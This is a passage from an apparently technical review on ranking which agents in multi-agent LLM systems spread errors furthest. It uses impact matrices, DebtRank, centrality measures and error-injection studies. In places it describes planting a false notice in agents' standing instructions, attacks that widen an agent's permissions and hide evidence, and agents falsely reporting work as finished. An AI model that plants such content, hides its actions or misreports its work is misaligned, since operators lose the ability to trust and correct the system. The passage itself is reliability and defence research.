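The operator first defines failure by choosing the tasks, the kind of error and the test that decides whether an output is bad. These choices mostly take people's time, and they can change the ranking. In a medical system that Lu and colleagues examined, replacing the model behind the "Specialist" agent slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement. Zhou and colleagues found that, in one arrangement, altered messages caused 99.6% of online shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repair tasks. With incomplete messages, the figures were 53% and 100%. Where automatic tests exist, they are preferable to a language model's judgement. *AgentCheck* (2026) treats its measured rate of spreading errors as an upper bound because its judge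 may report too many.

In the second step, the operator logs messages, file access, tool calls and approvals, and adds a link wherever one agent could have read another's output. Processing the logs takes little compute, but adding logging to an existing system requires engineering work.

**3. Estimating the weights** usually takes the most testing. The five-agent network has six links, so 100 tasks require 100 clean runs and 600 tests of a receiving agent, before any repeats. Ten agents that all read each other have 90 links and need 9,000 tests for the same 100 tasks. REPA can use fewer runs because each inserted error provides measurements at every agent it reaches. Yu and colleagues found that the range of the estimates was about a fifth as wide with 100 measurements per agent as with five. Using 150 helped only a little more.

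The method in *AgentSoV* needs no new runs because it fits a linear model to existing logs, which took about 11 seconds on one dataset. But it infers influence from patterns in ordinary runs, so two agents that both struggle with hard tasks could appear linked even if neither harms the other. It identified the step that caused a failure more often than the alternatives it was compared with, but still in only 37.5% and 39.3% of cases on two benchmarks. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which links to test first than for setting their weights.

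**4. Choose value weights.** Since this choice can change which agent ranks first, the operator should try several plausible sets of weights.

**5. Calculate the scores.** The computation takes almost no time for a small network, so the operator can repeat it many times to see whether errors in W change the ranking. With equal value weights, Planner's DebtRank is only slightly higher than Coder's, and it stays higher only if Planner's weight on Coder is above 0.727. Observing 64 failures in 80 tasks gives an estimate of 0.8, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, so the true weight could be as low as 0.71. Even if all the other weights were exact, 80 tasks would not quite be enough to tell which of the two agents is more dangerous.

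Errors in the weights also build up along a path. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and the visible failure. If five weights in a row were each 10% too high, their product would be 61% too high. Agents at the start of long chains would then look more dangerous than they are.

The eigenvector ranking can also depend on a link too weak to measure. If none of 80 tasks fails, the link's true weight could still be nearly 0.04. When the ranking depends on such a link, DebtRank is the safer choice.

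**6. Checking the estimates against failures not used to make them.** The operator makes each agent fail in turn on new tasks, lets the whole system run to the end and compares the damage with the predicted scores. This takes only one condition per agent, but each run is longer. In a debate where all the agents read each other, the number of tokens needed to leave agents out grows with the number of rounds times the square of the number of agents, according to *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025).

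An operator who only wants to rank the agents in a small, fixed system could skip the matrix and use these whole-system tests. Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time usually gave a similar ranking to a method that averages over many combinations of agents, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The rankings agreed much less when two agents had the same role, because either could do the other's job. The matrix is worth the extra work if the operator also wants to know which paths the harm spreads along, or to predict what would happen after rearranging the agents.

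The check should also include real failures from the system's history, since inserted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. With only five agents, a random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so the operator should compare the sizes of the losses as well as the order. A ranking by row sums is a useful baseline. If it predicts the damage as well as DebtRank and eigenvector centrality do, the operator doesn't need them for that system.

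## Does an agent's position predict how far its errors spread?

When one agent coordinates all the others, its position correctly identifies it as the most dangerous, but position predicts much less in other arrangements. Ranking agents by position alone would be convenient because it requires only a map of the links, not the thousands of tests needed to measure weights. With this aim, *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examines what the communication graph alone reveals about likely failures before any agent runs. Several teams have inserted errors at different places in a network and recorded how far the errors spread. They have rarely compared eigenvector centrality with simpler measures, and no published test on AI agents appears to use DebtRank.

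### An epidemic model of errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, apply the principal eigenvector to AI agents directly. They follow a single false claim and write s_i(t) for the probability that agent i holds it in round t. An agent holds the claim if it states it or relies on it in its output. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The probability changes from round to round:

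s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

Here a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise, so the reader's index comes first, unlike in the impact matrix. β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim from one other agent in one round, and is unrelated to the damping factor in Katz centrality. δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it. The product is the probability that agent i reads everything sent to it without adopting the claim. If β is 0.5 and the agent reads two others that both hold the claim, the product is 0.25, so the agent adopts the claim with probability 0.75.

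While few agents hold the claim, the rule is close to linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

The claim therefore starts to spread if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the principal eigenvalue of the table of links, A. An impact matrix in which every link had the weight β would have a principal eigenvalue λ equal to βρ(A).

The threshold is much lower than the earlier one, which required λ to exceed 1, because agents in this model keep repeating a claim until they drop it. Under the earlier rule, they passed on each bit of distress only once. How long agents keep repeating an error can therefore matter as much as how readily they accept it. In the five-agent example, where λ is 0.64, small failures die out under the earlier rule. If those agents kept repeating their errors and dropped only a tenth of them per round, the errors would at first grow by 54% per round.

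### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues checked the model on teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it. They chose the β and δ that best matched the average curve. The eigenvalues in the table follow from the links the paper describes.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final share of agents |
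|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a hub linked both ways to four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some random links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | depends on the links | – | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

The fitted curves are typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed ones. Each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four data points, so some of this closeness is to be expected.

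The threshold gives the wrong prediction for the chain. Like any acyclic workflow, the chain has a principal eigenvalue of zero, so the threshold implies that the codeword should not spread widely, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

The fitted values of β range from 0.37 to 0.92, although β is supposed to describe the agents and should stay the same when only the links change. The model probably overcounts repetition, since it treats four agents repeating the same codeword as four independent chances to adopt it. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads four such agents has an 84% chance of adopting the codeword each round, not far from the 92% for an agent in the chain that reads just one. Extra sources seem to add little beyond the first. An operator therefore can't measure β in one arrangement and assume it holds in another.

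These fits also say almost nothing about position. The model starts every agent at the same average level, whichever agent actually received the codeword.

### Hub against worker

Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They added it to the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work in each of six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. The teams had only three or four agents, but several included a reviewer to catch mistakes. However, an error in standing instructions is more likely to persist than an ordinary mistake, because the agent rereads it whenever it acts.

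They then tested position in two star-shaped teams, each with a manager and three workers:

| Framework | Error starts at the manager | Error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The paper presents this as support for a rule that an error is most dangerous in the agent with the largest entry in the principal eigenvector. The manager has the largest entry, but it also has the most links and sits on every path between two workers, so counting links would have picked the same agent. The test shows that hubs are dangerous, but not that the eigenvector identifies dangerous agents better than a simpler measure.

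The size of the gap is more informative, and the eigenvector doesn't explain it. In a four-agent star with equal links, the manager's influence score is only 1.7 times a worker's. The manager has three times as many links, which is closer to the observed ratios but still far too low. The fitted model does worst of all. With the star's values of 0.67 for β and 0 for δ, an error that starts at a worker reaches about 99% of a four-agent team within five rounds, almost the same as one that starts at the manager. Far above the threshold, everyone adopts the error sooner or later, and position affects only the speed. (The codeword and the notice are different errors, so the true β may differ too.)

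Unequal weights are a more likely explanation. Workers carry out the manager's directives, but the manager decides what to do with their results. A table of links that contains only zeros and ones gives both directions the same weight.

Part of the gap may reflect whether the agent that received the notice used it, rather than how far the error spread. If the percentages are average shares of the team, as in the paper's other tests, a single agent that adopts the error counts for 25%. The averages for workers are lower than that, so an agent can have adopted the error in at most 64% of the CrewAI runs and 39% of the LangGraph runs. In the rest, even the worker that received the notice never used it. LangGraph's manager calls on one worker at a time, and it may not have called on that one.

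Xie and colleagues also mistakenly use one eigenvector to measure both where an error accumulates and which starting agent is most dangerous. In a directed network, vulnerability scores measure the first and influence scores measure the second, and the two can differ. The scores are the same in a star with equal links in both directions, so the experiment couldn't reveal the difference.

### When agents average what they read

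The epidemic model assumes that every additional source raises the risk, but *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) finds an effect closer to averaging. It studies opinions instead of factual errors, using 56 values from a psychological questionnaire, such as equality and national security. Agents answer yes-or-no questions about a value, and a language model scores from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer endorses it.

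To measure susceptibility, they had one agent read five answers, some of them from agents told to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. Susceptibility is the number of points by which the reader's score moves when the average score of what it reads moves by one point. These are the averages over all 56 values:

| Model | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
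| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

None of these models is recent, so the differences between their numbers matter more than the exact values. One agent could pass on almost twice as much of an error as another in an identical position.

The topic mattered even more than the model. With Qwen3-8B, susceptibility was 0.98 for one value and 0.28 for another. Susceptibility was also higher when the five answers came from agents with different backgrounds, even when their average score stayed about the same. A single weight for each pair of agents therefore averages over topics and circumstances in which susceptibility may differ considerably.

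On the other hand, the response was roughly linear. For a typical value, a straight line explained about three quarters of the variation in the reader's score, with both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. This is some of the first direct support for DebtRank's assumption that half the distress causes half the harm, at least for opinions.

If an agent responds to the average of what it reads, each new source reduces the influence of the existing ones, and the weights pointing at the agent always add up to its susceptibility. The principal eigenvalue λ of an impact matrix can't exceed the matrix's largest column total, so if every agent's susceptibility is below 1, λ is below 1 too, however many links the operator adds. The earlier example of a planner with identical workers assumed instead that harm from different workers adds up. Whether more links make a system more or less fragile depends on which assumption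 is right, and the low β for the team in which everyone reads everyone suggests that the actual behavior is somewhere between the two.

Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, with each agent reading the whole previous layer, and biased every agent in the first layer to test how far the shift in opinion would travel. The shift faded slowly for the value with a susceptibility of 0.98 and quickly for the one with 0.28. This matches what averaging predicts, which is that 94% of the initial shift would remain after three more layers in the first case and 2% in the second.

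### A structural formula that explained little

Liu and colleagues also biased one agent at a time in six arrangements, including a chain, a star and a tree, all with Qwen3-8B. The bias affected the final outputs more when it started at a central agent or could reach more of the output agents. It had less effect when the biased agent also read answers from many unbiased agents, which diluted the bias.

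They then combined these observations in a formula:

predicted effect = susceptibility × R / (1 + number of inputs)

R is the share of output agents that the biased agent can reach by following links. Across 144 combinations of value, arrangement and position, the correlation between the effects the formula predicted and the actual effects was only 0.34, so the formula explained 12% of the variance. The correlation was 0.67 when every agent read every other and 0.52 in the chain. In the star it was −0.23, meaning the formula tended to predict larger effects where the actual effects were smaller.

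Structure could still account for some of the unexplained 88% of the spread. The analysis pools networks with between 4 and 11 nodes, and the paper warns that the size of the effect isn't comparable across them. The formula also treats an output one step away the same as an output four steps away. The study tested neither eigenvector centrality nor DebtRank, and eigenvector centrality would have failed because the study unrolls repeated rounds into a network without loops. The result does show that an operator can't just measure each model's susceptibility once and predict the rest from the diagram. REPA, which combines measured responses along every path, ranked effects far better, though in a different test.

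### First, last or in the middle

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) inserted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer fell. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least, because later steps could often correct them. Harm rose strongly with the number of inputs a step had and was almost unrelated to the number of steps that read its output.

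This looks bad for every measure in this comparison. Counting outgoing links, the simplest way to rank agents by the harm they do, predicted almost nothing here. The last step was the most dangerous, but no agents read its output, so it would get an influence score and a DebtRank of zero, like Reporter.

The fault is that the network leaves out the person who uses the final answer, which is the only output Ro and colleagues care about. An operator who also cares only about the final answer can add that person as a node, assign all the value to that node and link the last agent to it. DebtRank then counts a bad final answer as harm. The same change would help with Reporter in the five-agent example, if the customer acts on what Reporter writes.

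The finding about inputs seems to contradict ValueFlow, where a biased agent did less harm when it read from many other agents. The results probably differ because the errors enter at different points. More than half of the faults in Sherlock replace a step's output, so nothing the step reads can dilute them. ValueFlow instead places biased answers among the other things an agent reads. An entry in the impact matrix describes a complete failure, which is closer to the faults in Sherlock. Steps that combine many inputs may also tend to come late in a workflow, which would explain part of the harm.

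Whether later agents can correct an error depends on what they can see besides the previous agent's output. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, used a chain of four steps to solve 120 difficult arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong answer in the first step. When each later step saw only the output of the one before, a chain built on Qwen3-14B kept 37% of the accuracy it had without the error. When the later steps could also read the original problem, it kept 69%. Showing the problem only to the step right after the error was enough to get the benefit.

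The agents, the error and its position were the same in both versions, yet the loss fell by half. The improvement came from the content of the problem rather than the longer prompt, since it disappeared when the researchers replaced the words with blanks. Results were similar with two other models. With a fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the fault caused no detectable loss to begin with. A measure based only on the agents' positions would give the first step the same score in both versions, but measured weights would differ.

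By contrast, a slant in ValueFlow's writing test reached the finished essays almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues told a planning agent to let the value of detachment from worldly concerns shape its outlines, but gave the two agents after it no such instruction. On a scale from 1 to 7, the outlines scored 7.00 for detachment and the finished essays 6.89, compared with 3.00 for both in normal runs. Nothing in the essay topic contradicted the slant, so the later agents had no reason to correct it.

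### Larger networks

Position may matter more in large networks where a few agents have far more links than the rest. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had all settled on the same one of two words. They then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word and looked for the smallest number that would make the whole population switch. To make this feasible, they recorded how four language models respond to every possible recent history and ran the simulation using those records.

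In the most unequal network, the median share of stubborn agents needed was 3% when they had the most links, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. In a more even network, the shares were 6%, 13% and 15%. Position predicts influence here, but a group of agents that never change their minds is a harsher test than a single mistake.

The study ranks agents only by their number of links, and more elaborate measures would add little in its networks. These connect agents at random, so a well-connected agent doesn't have unusually well-connected neighbours, and eigenvector centrality should give much the same order as a simple count. A control experiment also supports this. As the population first settled on a word, well-connected agents reached 80% agreement with their partners slightly before the others did. Shuffling everyone's partners before each exchange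 left this head start almost unchanged, so it came from the number of contacts rather than their identity.

A real network of agents shows a similar overlap between measures. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyses who comments on whose posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The correlation between an agent's PageRank and the number of agents that commented on its posts was 0.80. The study didn't trace failures, but this correlation suggests that an operator of such a network could start by counting how many agents comment on each agent's posts.

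### The one direct comparison

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) seems to contain the only direct comparison of eigenvector centrality with another centrality measure on AI agents. The other measure is betweenness, which scores an agent by how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. The researchers built 30 small workflows for tasks such as planning trips and suggesting gifts. In some, the agents work in a fixed sequence. In others, an orchestrator decides which agent acts next, or a router sends each request down one of several fixed branches.

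They also tested their own method, CAIR, which replaces each agent's output with a very different but still valid one and measures how much the rest of the run changes. The table shows how often each method's top agent matched the top agent in a reference ranking.

| Workflow | Eigenvector | Betweenness | CAIR | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 48% | 29% | 35% | 19% |
| Orchestrator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
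| Router | 0% | 0% | 93% | 12% |
| Overall | 49% | 43% | 76% | 16% |

Every method finds the hub in workflows with an orchestrator, so these workflows are no better than the star-shaped teams for telling the measures apart. The eigenvector has an advantage only in sequences. When the full ranking is compared instead of just the top agent, betweenness does better overall, with a similarity to the reference of 50% against 42%. A random order scores 34%.

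Both measures fail with routers because they use a fixed map that contains every branch, while any one request activates only one. The same weakness appears in a larger example, in which Giloni and colleagues gave three requests to a team with a research group and a writing group. One request ruled out any writing and another ruled out searching the web. Eigenvector centrality and betweenness each produced the same ranking all three times, even though half the team was idle for two of the requests. Measured weights would help only if the operator estimated them separately for each kind of request.

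The reference ranking is open to question. The researchers produced it by training a statistical model on 150 recorded runs of each function and scoring each agent by its contribution to predicting the final output. This measures influence in ordinary runs, not the harm a failure would do. When two members of the research team reviewed cases where CAIR and the reference disagreed, they preferred CAIR's ranking 58% of the time.

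The comparison therefore doesn't show whether eigenvector centrality or betweenness better predicts how far errors spread, and there appear to be no such tests of Katz centrality or PageRank. A useful test would need networks on which the measures disagree, such as the five-agent example, where direct harm ranks Coder first but the influence scores and DebtRank with equal value weights rank Searcher first. Making each agent fail in a real team with that structure would show which ranking better matches the actual damage.

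## How does dependence between AI agents differ from a loan?

Unlike a loan, one AI agent's dependence on another has no fixed size and may not exist until a task is under way. Some of these differences hardly affect the rankings, and an operator can correct for others by measuring the weights differently. The rankings fail when harm depends on several agents agreeing, or when the matrix omits important links because they form only during a task. Darius and colleagues suggest that the collapse of a financial system has an interaction structure that probably doesn't occur in any other domain. But nothing in the impact matrix is specific to money, so its assumptions are worth checking one at a time.

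### An error can reach any number of readers

A lender can't lose more than it has lent. The borrower's debts also limit the direct harm it can do. A bank that owes other banks 10 can cost them at most 10 in unpaid loans, whether it has one lender or fifty.

An agent can send a wrong figure to fifty readers as easily as to one, and each reader gets a full copy. If every reader has a weight of 0.5, going from one reader to fifty raises the total direct distress from 0.5 to 25. A reader may rely less on the figure if it has other sources, as ValueFlow found, but its reliance doesn't depend on how many other readers receive the figure.

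Both rankings still work despite this difference, because each weight in the matrix only has to lie between 0 and 1, so a row can hold any number of large entries. However, researchers often estimate missing loans from each bank's published totals, which agents don't have. An operator also has to update the matrix whenever an agent gains a reader.

The upper limit on distress is a bigger problem because a bank's shareholders can't lose more than its equity, whereas an agent of little value to a company could delete the company's whole customer database. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) call the records, accounts and systems that an agent's action can reach its "blast radius". They warn that an attack can widen it by activating permissions the agent doesn't normally use. An operator can include such damage in DebtRank by adding the database as a node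 with its own value weight.

### Why agents have no equivalent of capital

A bank's equity, which regulators call capital, absorbs losses from any source and shrinks with each one. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, argue that AI agents have no equivalent.

Nagaraj and Lee start their argument with units. A bank's capital and losses are both amounts of money, so a single number can cover everything it might lose. An agent could leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same session, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit. In their view, choosing a conversion rate anyway hides a value judgement.

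A dollar of capital also offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Protection against agents' mistakes comes from separate measures, such as human review, the ability to undo actions and narrow permissions. These can't replace each other; spare review capacity, for example, doesn't make a payment reversible. The amount of harm they prevent isn't fixed either, because review catches an unpredictable fraction of bad actions and an emergency stop helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

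Finally, a bank can replace lost money, but nobody can take back a leaked dataset. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, such as never giving the agent access to the data. They prove that no amount of spending on detection and rollback can keep such harm within a strict limit. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, so it doesn't cover systems in which a person must approve each deletion in advance.

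This argument weakens the impact matrix less than it might seem to, because weights measured by inserting errors already reflect whatever the receiving agent catches. The objection about units applies to DebtRank's total, which adds up all harm on one scale. An operator who accepts the objection can calculate separate scores for leaks, payments and so on, each with its own value weights, and give extra protection to any agent that ranks high on any list.

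An agent's checks don't run out, which the matrix also can't show. If Coder spots three quarters of the false statements in its instructions today, it can do the same tomorrow, though it may miss some kinds of error every time. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes tests in which researchers inserted errors into six systems of agents. The systems resisted syntactic errors, such as code that breaks the rules of the programming language, better than semantic ones, such as code that runs but does the wrong thing. How often messages contained errors mattered more than how many errors each one had, whereas only the total number of errors would matter if agents had something like equity.

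DebtRank adds up successive errors as if each one weakened the agent, so its scores are more reliable for one large error than for many small ones.

### Agents can recover

In DebtRank, distress never falls. That is a fair approximation for a banking crisis, because a bank usually takes far longer to rebuild its equity than losses take to spread.

Agents can correct an error within the same task. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the inserted error had a recorded effect on later work in about 14,200 runs, and 1,457 of those runs, about one in ten, still succeeded. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that when some members of a group were faulty, groups built on language models were more reliable than groups of traditional agents, in networks of various shapes.

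But correction is unreliable. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models by inserting errors into their own reasoning. All the models showed some ability to correct the errors, but success rates fell by an average of 78% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42% for larger ones. Only R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, had no meaningful drop.

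The 2012 version of DebtRank can't represent a correction, because each agent passes on distress only once. The 2015 revision nearly can, because it passes on changes in distress. If Searcher corrects itself and its distress falls from 1 to 0, Planner's distress falls by 0.9 in the next step. In Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues' rule for loans, a loan's value rises and falls with the borrower's equity, except that a loan to a defaulted bank stays at zero. For agents, an operator would have to remove that exception and keep distress from going below zero.

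This repair assumes that agents accept a correction as readily as the original error. The agents in the AI Village kept looking for the invented mailing list despite repeated corrections. Corrections may therefore need their own, smaller weights. An operator could measure these by sending a correction after each inserted error.

Some of the systems in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* did better with inserted errors than without them. A link with that effect would need a negative weight, which the matrix doesn't allow. With negative weights, the matrix would no longer be guaranteed to have a principal eigenvector without negative entries. The operator can record such a link as zero.

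Error correction can also change the ranking. Other agents have more chances to catch an early error than a late one, so a ranking that leaves out later corrections tends to overrate the agents at the start of a workflow.

### Rereading the same error

An agent that rereads its notes or earlier messages also rereads any mistakes it made in them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong.

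The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The score counted only whether the model did the latest addition correctly, so the drop in accuracy was not just an old mistake carried forward. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, did not.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that errors in a model's earlier turns can lead it to wrong answers even on problems it otherwise answers confidently. Across a set of spatial reasoning problems, the correlation between a model's accuracy with and without such errors was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent's results on tests without such errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well it copes with its own mistakes.

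The 2012 version of DebtRank does not allow repeated transmission, and researchers continued to use it after the revision appeared. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) uses it partly because it is more widely used than the revision.

Broderick, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Risk Analysis of Surety Bonds*, made the opposite choice for contractors in fields such as construction. A surety bond is an insurer's guarantee that a contractor will finish a project, and contractors often rely on subcontractors. The researchers point out that DebtRank stops risk from passing repeatedly around a loop, whereas in their networks "repeated impacts of earlier failures are precisely what matter". In their model, the probability that contractor i fails in the next step is

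(1 − α_i) r_i + α_i Σ_j w_ij X_j

Here r_i is the contractor's own risk of failure, and α_i is the probability that its subcontractors' failures affect it. w_ij is the share of its subcontracted work that goes to firm j, and X_j is 1 if j has just failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose a contractor has its own risk of 5% and an α of 0.25, and splits its subcontracted work 60–40 between two firms with risks of 20% and 10%. The firms' average risk, weighted by their shares of the work, is 16%. The contractor's long-run risk is then 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 16%, or 7.75%.

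The model recalculates every contractor's state at each step, so a contractor can fail, recover and fail again. A contractor can also have a link to itself, which makes another failure more likely after the first. To rank contractors, Broderick and colleagues add up the effects along chains of any length, including chains that return to the same contractor, much as the 2015 revision of DebtRank does for small failures. In an insurer's data on a network of about 30,000 organisations, including these network effects raised the estimated risk by only about 2%.

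A link from an agent to itself can represent memory. Its weight is the share of the agent's error that returns through its own notes in the next round. If Planner has a self-link of 0.6 in the five-agent example, the principal eigenvalue λ rises from 0.640 to 0.947, and Planner overtakes Searcher in the influence ranking. With a self-link of 0.68, λ reaches 1, so small failures no longer die out.

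The 2012 version's ban on repeats hides most of this effect. With the self-link at 0.6, a failure of 0.01 at Planner grows to 0.125 in the 2015 revision but only to 0.019 in the 2012 version. The revision with a measured self-link is therefore the better choice for agents with a memory. But neither version counts the separate tasks an error spoils. If an agent rereads a false note before every task, the total harm keeps growing until someone deletes the note.

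### One matrix for each kind of failure

When a borrower collapses and repays nothing, its lender loses the same amount whatever the cause. Between agents, the damage from an error depends on its content, as the differences between topics in ValueFlow showed. When Yu and colleagues predicted the effect of inserted errors with a single number, the rank correlation averaged 0.19, compared with 0.47 when they used a matrix covering four kinds of error.

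Some errors also stay hidden longer, which gives them more time to spread. In one set of failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a median of 5 steps between an invented fact and the visible failure, 6 for a bad decision and 8.5 for a misread observation, although the last figure comes from only ten runs. Deliberate attacks may need a separate matrix. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attack can make an agent misbehave, hide the evidence and widen its access at the same time, so tests with accidental errors would understate the harm.

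Suppose the five agents face two kinds of failure. In one, an agent passes on an outdated fact about a piece of software, and the original weights apply. In the other, an agent wrongly reports that its work is finished. Such a report does little harm if it comes from Searcher, but the other agents rely heavily on Coder's. The weights are again invented:

| Link | Outdated fact | False report of finished work |
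|---|---|---|
| Searcher to Planner | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Planner to Coder | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Coder to Planner | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Coder to Tester | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coder to Reporter | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tester to Planner | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With equal value weights, the 2015 revision of DebtRank gives these scores for complete failures:

| A failure of … | Outdated fact | False report | Average of the two scores | Score from averaged weights |
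|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searcher** | 0.552 | 0.093 | 0.322 | 0.384 |
| **Planner** | 0.352 | 0.138 | 0.245 | 0.248 |
| **Coder** | 0.320 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.381 |
| **Tester** | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.212 | 0.238 |
| **Reporter** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searcher is the most dangerous agent for outdated facts, and Coder is for false reports. The influence ranking changes in the same way.

If both kinds of failure are equally likely, the average of the two scores puts Coder clearly first. Averaging the weights before calculating the scores puts Searcher slightly ahead, but that treats each error as half outdated fact and half false report at every link, which never happens in this example. The operator should therefore score each kind of failure separately and then average the scores, weighting each by how likely that failure is.

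This repair requires the operator to test every link again for each additional kind of failure. It also assumes that an error stays the same kind as it spreads. If an outdated fact can lead to a false report, each link needs a small matrix, as in REPA.

### When several sources agree

If two borrowers collapse, their lender loses the sum of the two loans. DebtRank adds up harm from different agents in the same way, but an agent might reject a false claim from one source and accept it from three. Reid and colleagues describe a failure they call "conformity bias", in which agents reach a false consensus because they reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

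Suppose Planner asks three search agents the same question and follows the majority. As with backup agents, testing one agent at a time gives all three a weight of zero, but Planner fails completely if any two give the same wrong answer. Raising the weights to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because DebtRank then correctly shows complete failure when two agents fail but wrongly shows half that damage when only one does.

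It is unclear how common such jumps are. The response in ValueFlow was roughly linear, and the fits by Xie and colleagues suggest that additional agents repeating a claim add little. But in simulations by Passaro and colleagues, a whole population switched to a different word once enough stubborn agents used it. Broderick and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may miss similar effects, because a contractor may cope with isolated failures but not with more than a certain number.

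Nagaraj and Lee write that when agents respond to each other, the total harm becomes "a fixed point rather than a sum". Suppose each agent's error rate is 10% plus half the average rate of the others. The rates are consistent only when every agent is at 20%, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. The 2015 revision can handle this because it follows distress around loops until it settles. But agents may also defer to each other more under stress. If they added 0.8 of the others' average instead of half, the rate would be 50%. A matrix measured in calm conditions would not reflect this increase.

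The ranking can still be right for single failures, but it doesn't work for groups of agents that fail together. An operator can test groups directly, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The best groups to test first are those whose agents give the same reader the same kind of information.

### Links that form during a task

Every loan between banks leaves a record, even if supervisors can't always see it. The surety-bond model also keeps its network of contracts fixed. Broderick and colleagues show that their calculation still converges if the contracts change, as long as contractors and project owners keep their roles.

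Agents' roles can be less stable than those of a lender and borrower. A coding agent may start several workers halfway through a job, and an agent with access to a shared folder can begin reading another agent's files at any time. A failure can also create links, since a planner with a wrong plan may start workers that a correct plan would not have needed.

Agents can also persuade each other in plain English, which Nagaraj and Lee treat as a second channel alongside the technical connections. They write the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn as cq + c′p, where cq covers technical connections and c′p covers persuasion. Each term multiplies a number of contacts by the chance of compromising each one.

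Three technical contacts at 0.2 each and five conversations at 0.1 each add up to 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. Because the total exceeds 1, the problem spreads, although neither channel could sustain it alone. An operator who mapped only the technical connections would get 0.6 and expect the problem to die out. If persuasion through conversation exceeded 1 on its own, cutting every technical connection would not stop the spread.

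A single fixed matrix is therefore unreliable for systems whose links change. Multiplying each weight by how often its link appears doesn't fix this, because the averaged weights don't show which links appear together. Suppose the links from Searcher to Planner and from Planner to Coder each appear in half of all runs and pass on errors at full strength. A failure of Searcher then harms Coder in half of all runs if the two links always appear together, and in none if they never do. Multiplying the two averaged weights gives 0.25 in both cases.

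An operator can avoid this by scoring the agents separately for each logged run, using only the links active in that run, and then averaging the scores. The result covers only links that appear in the logs, so the operator should include runs with inserted failures, because agents may then contact others they normally don't.

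## What do the measures miss when agents share a model?

Both rankings miss failures that reach several agents without passing between them. Suppose all five agents in the example run on the same language model, and an update makes that model confuse two versions of a programming library. Searcher picks the wrong documentation, Coder calls functions that no longer exist, and Tester writes tests that expect those functions. The message logs contain mistakes by several agents on the same day, but an impact matrix built from those logs has no entry for the update that caused them.

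Agents that share a model are exposed to common-cause failure, in which several nodes fail together because they share a component, such as a model, provider, tool or document. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe running every agent on one base model as the status quo, because using different models takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. They warn that a single unusual input can then make all the agents fail at once, and that the agents' answers can look reliable because they agree.

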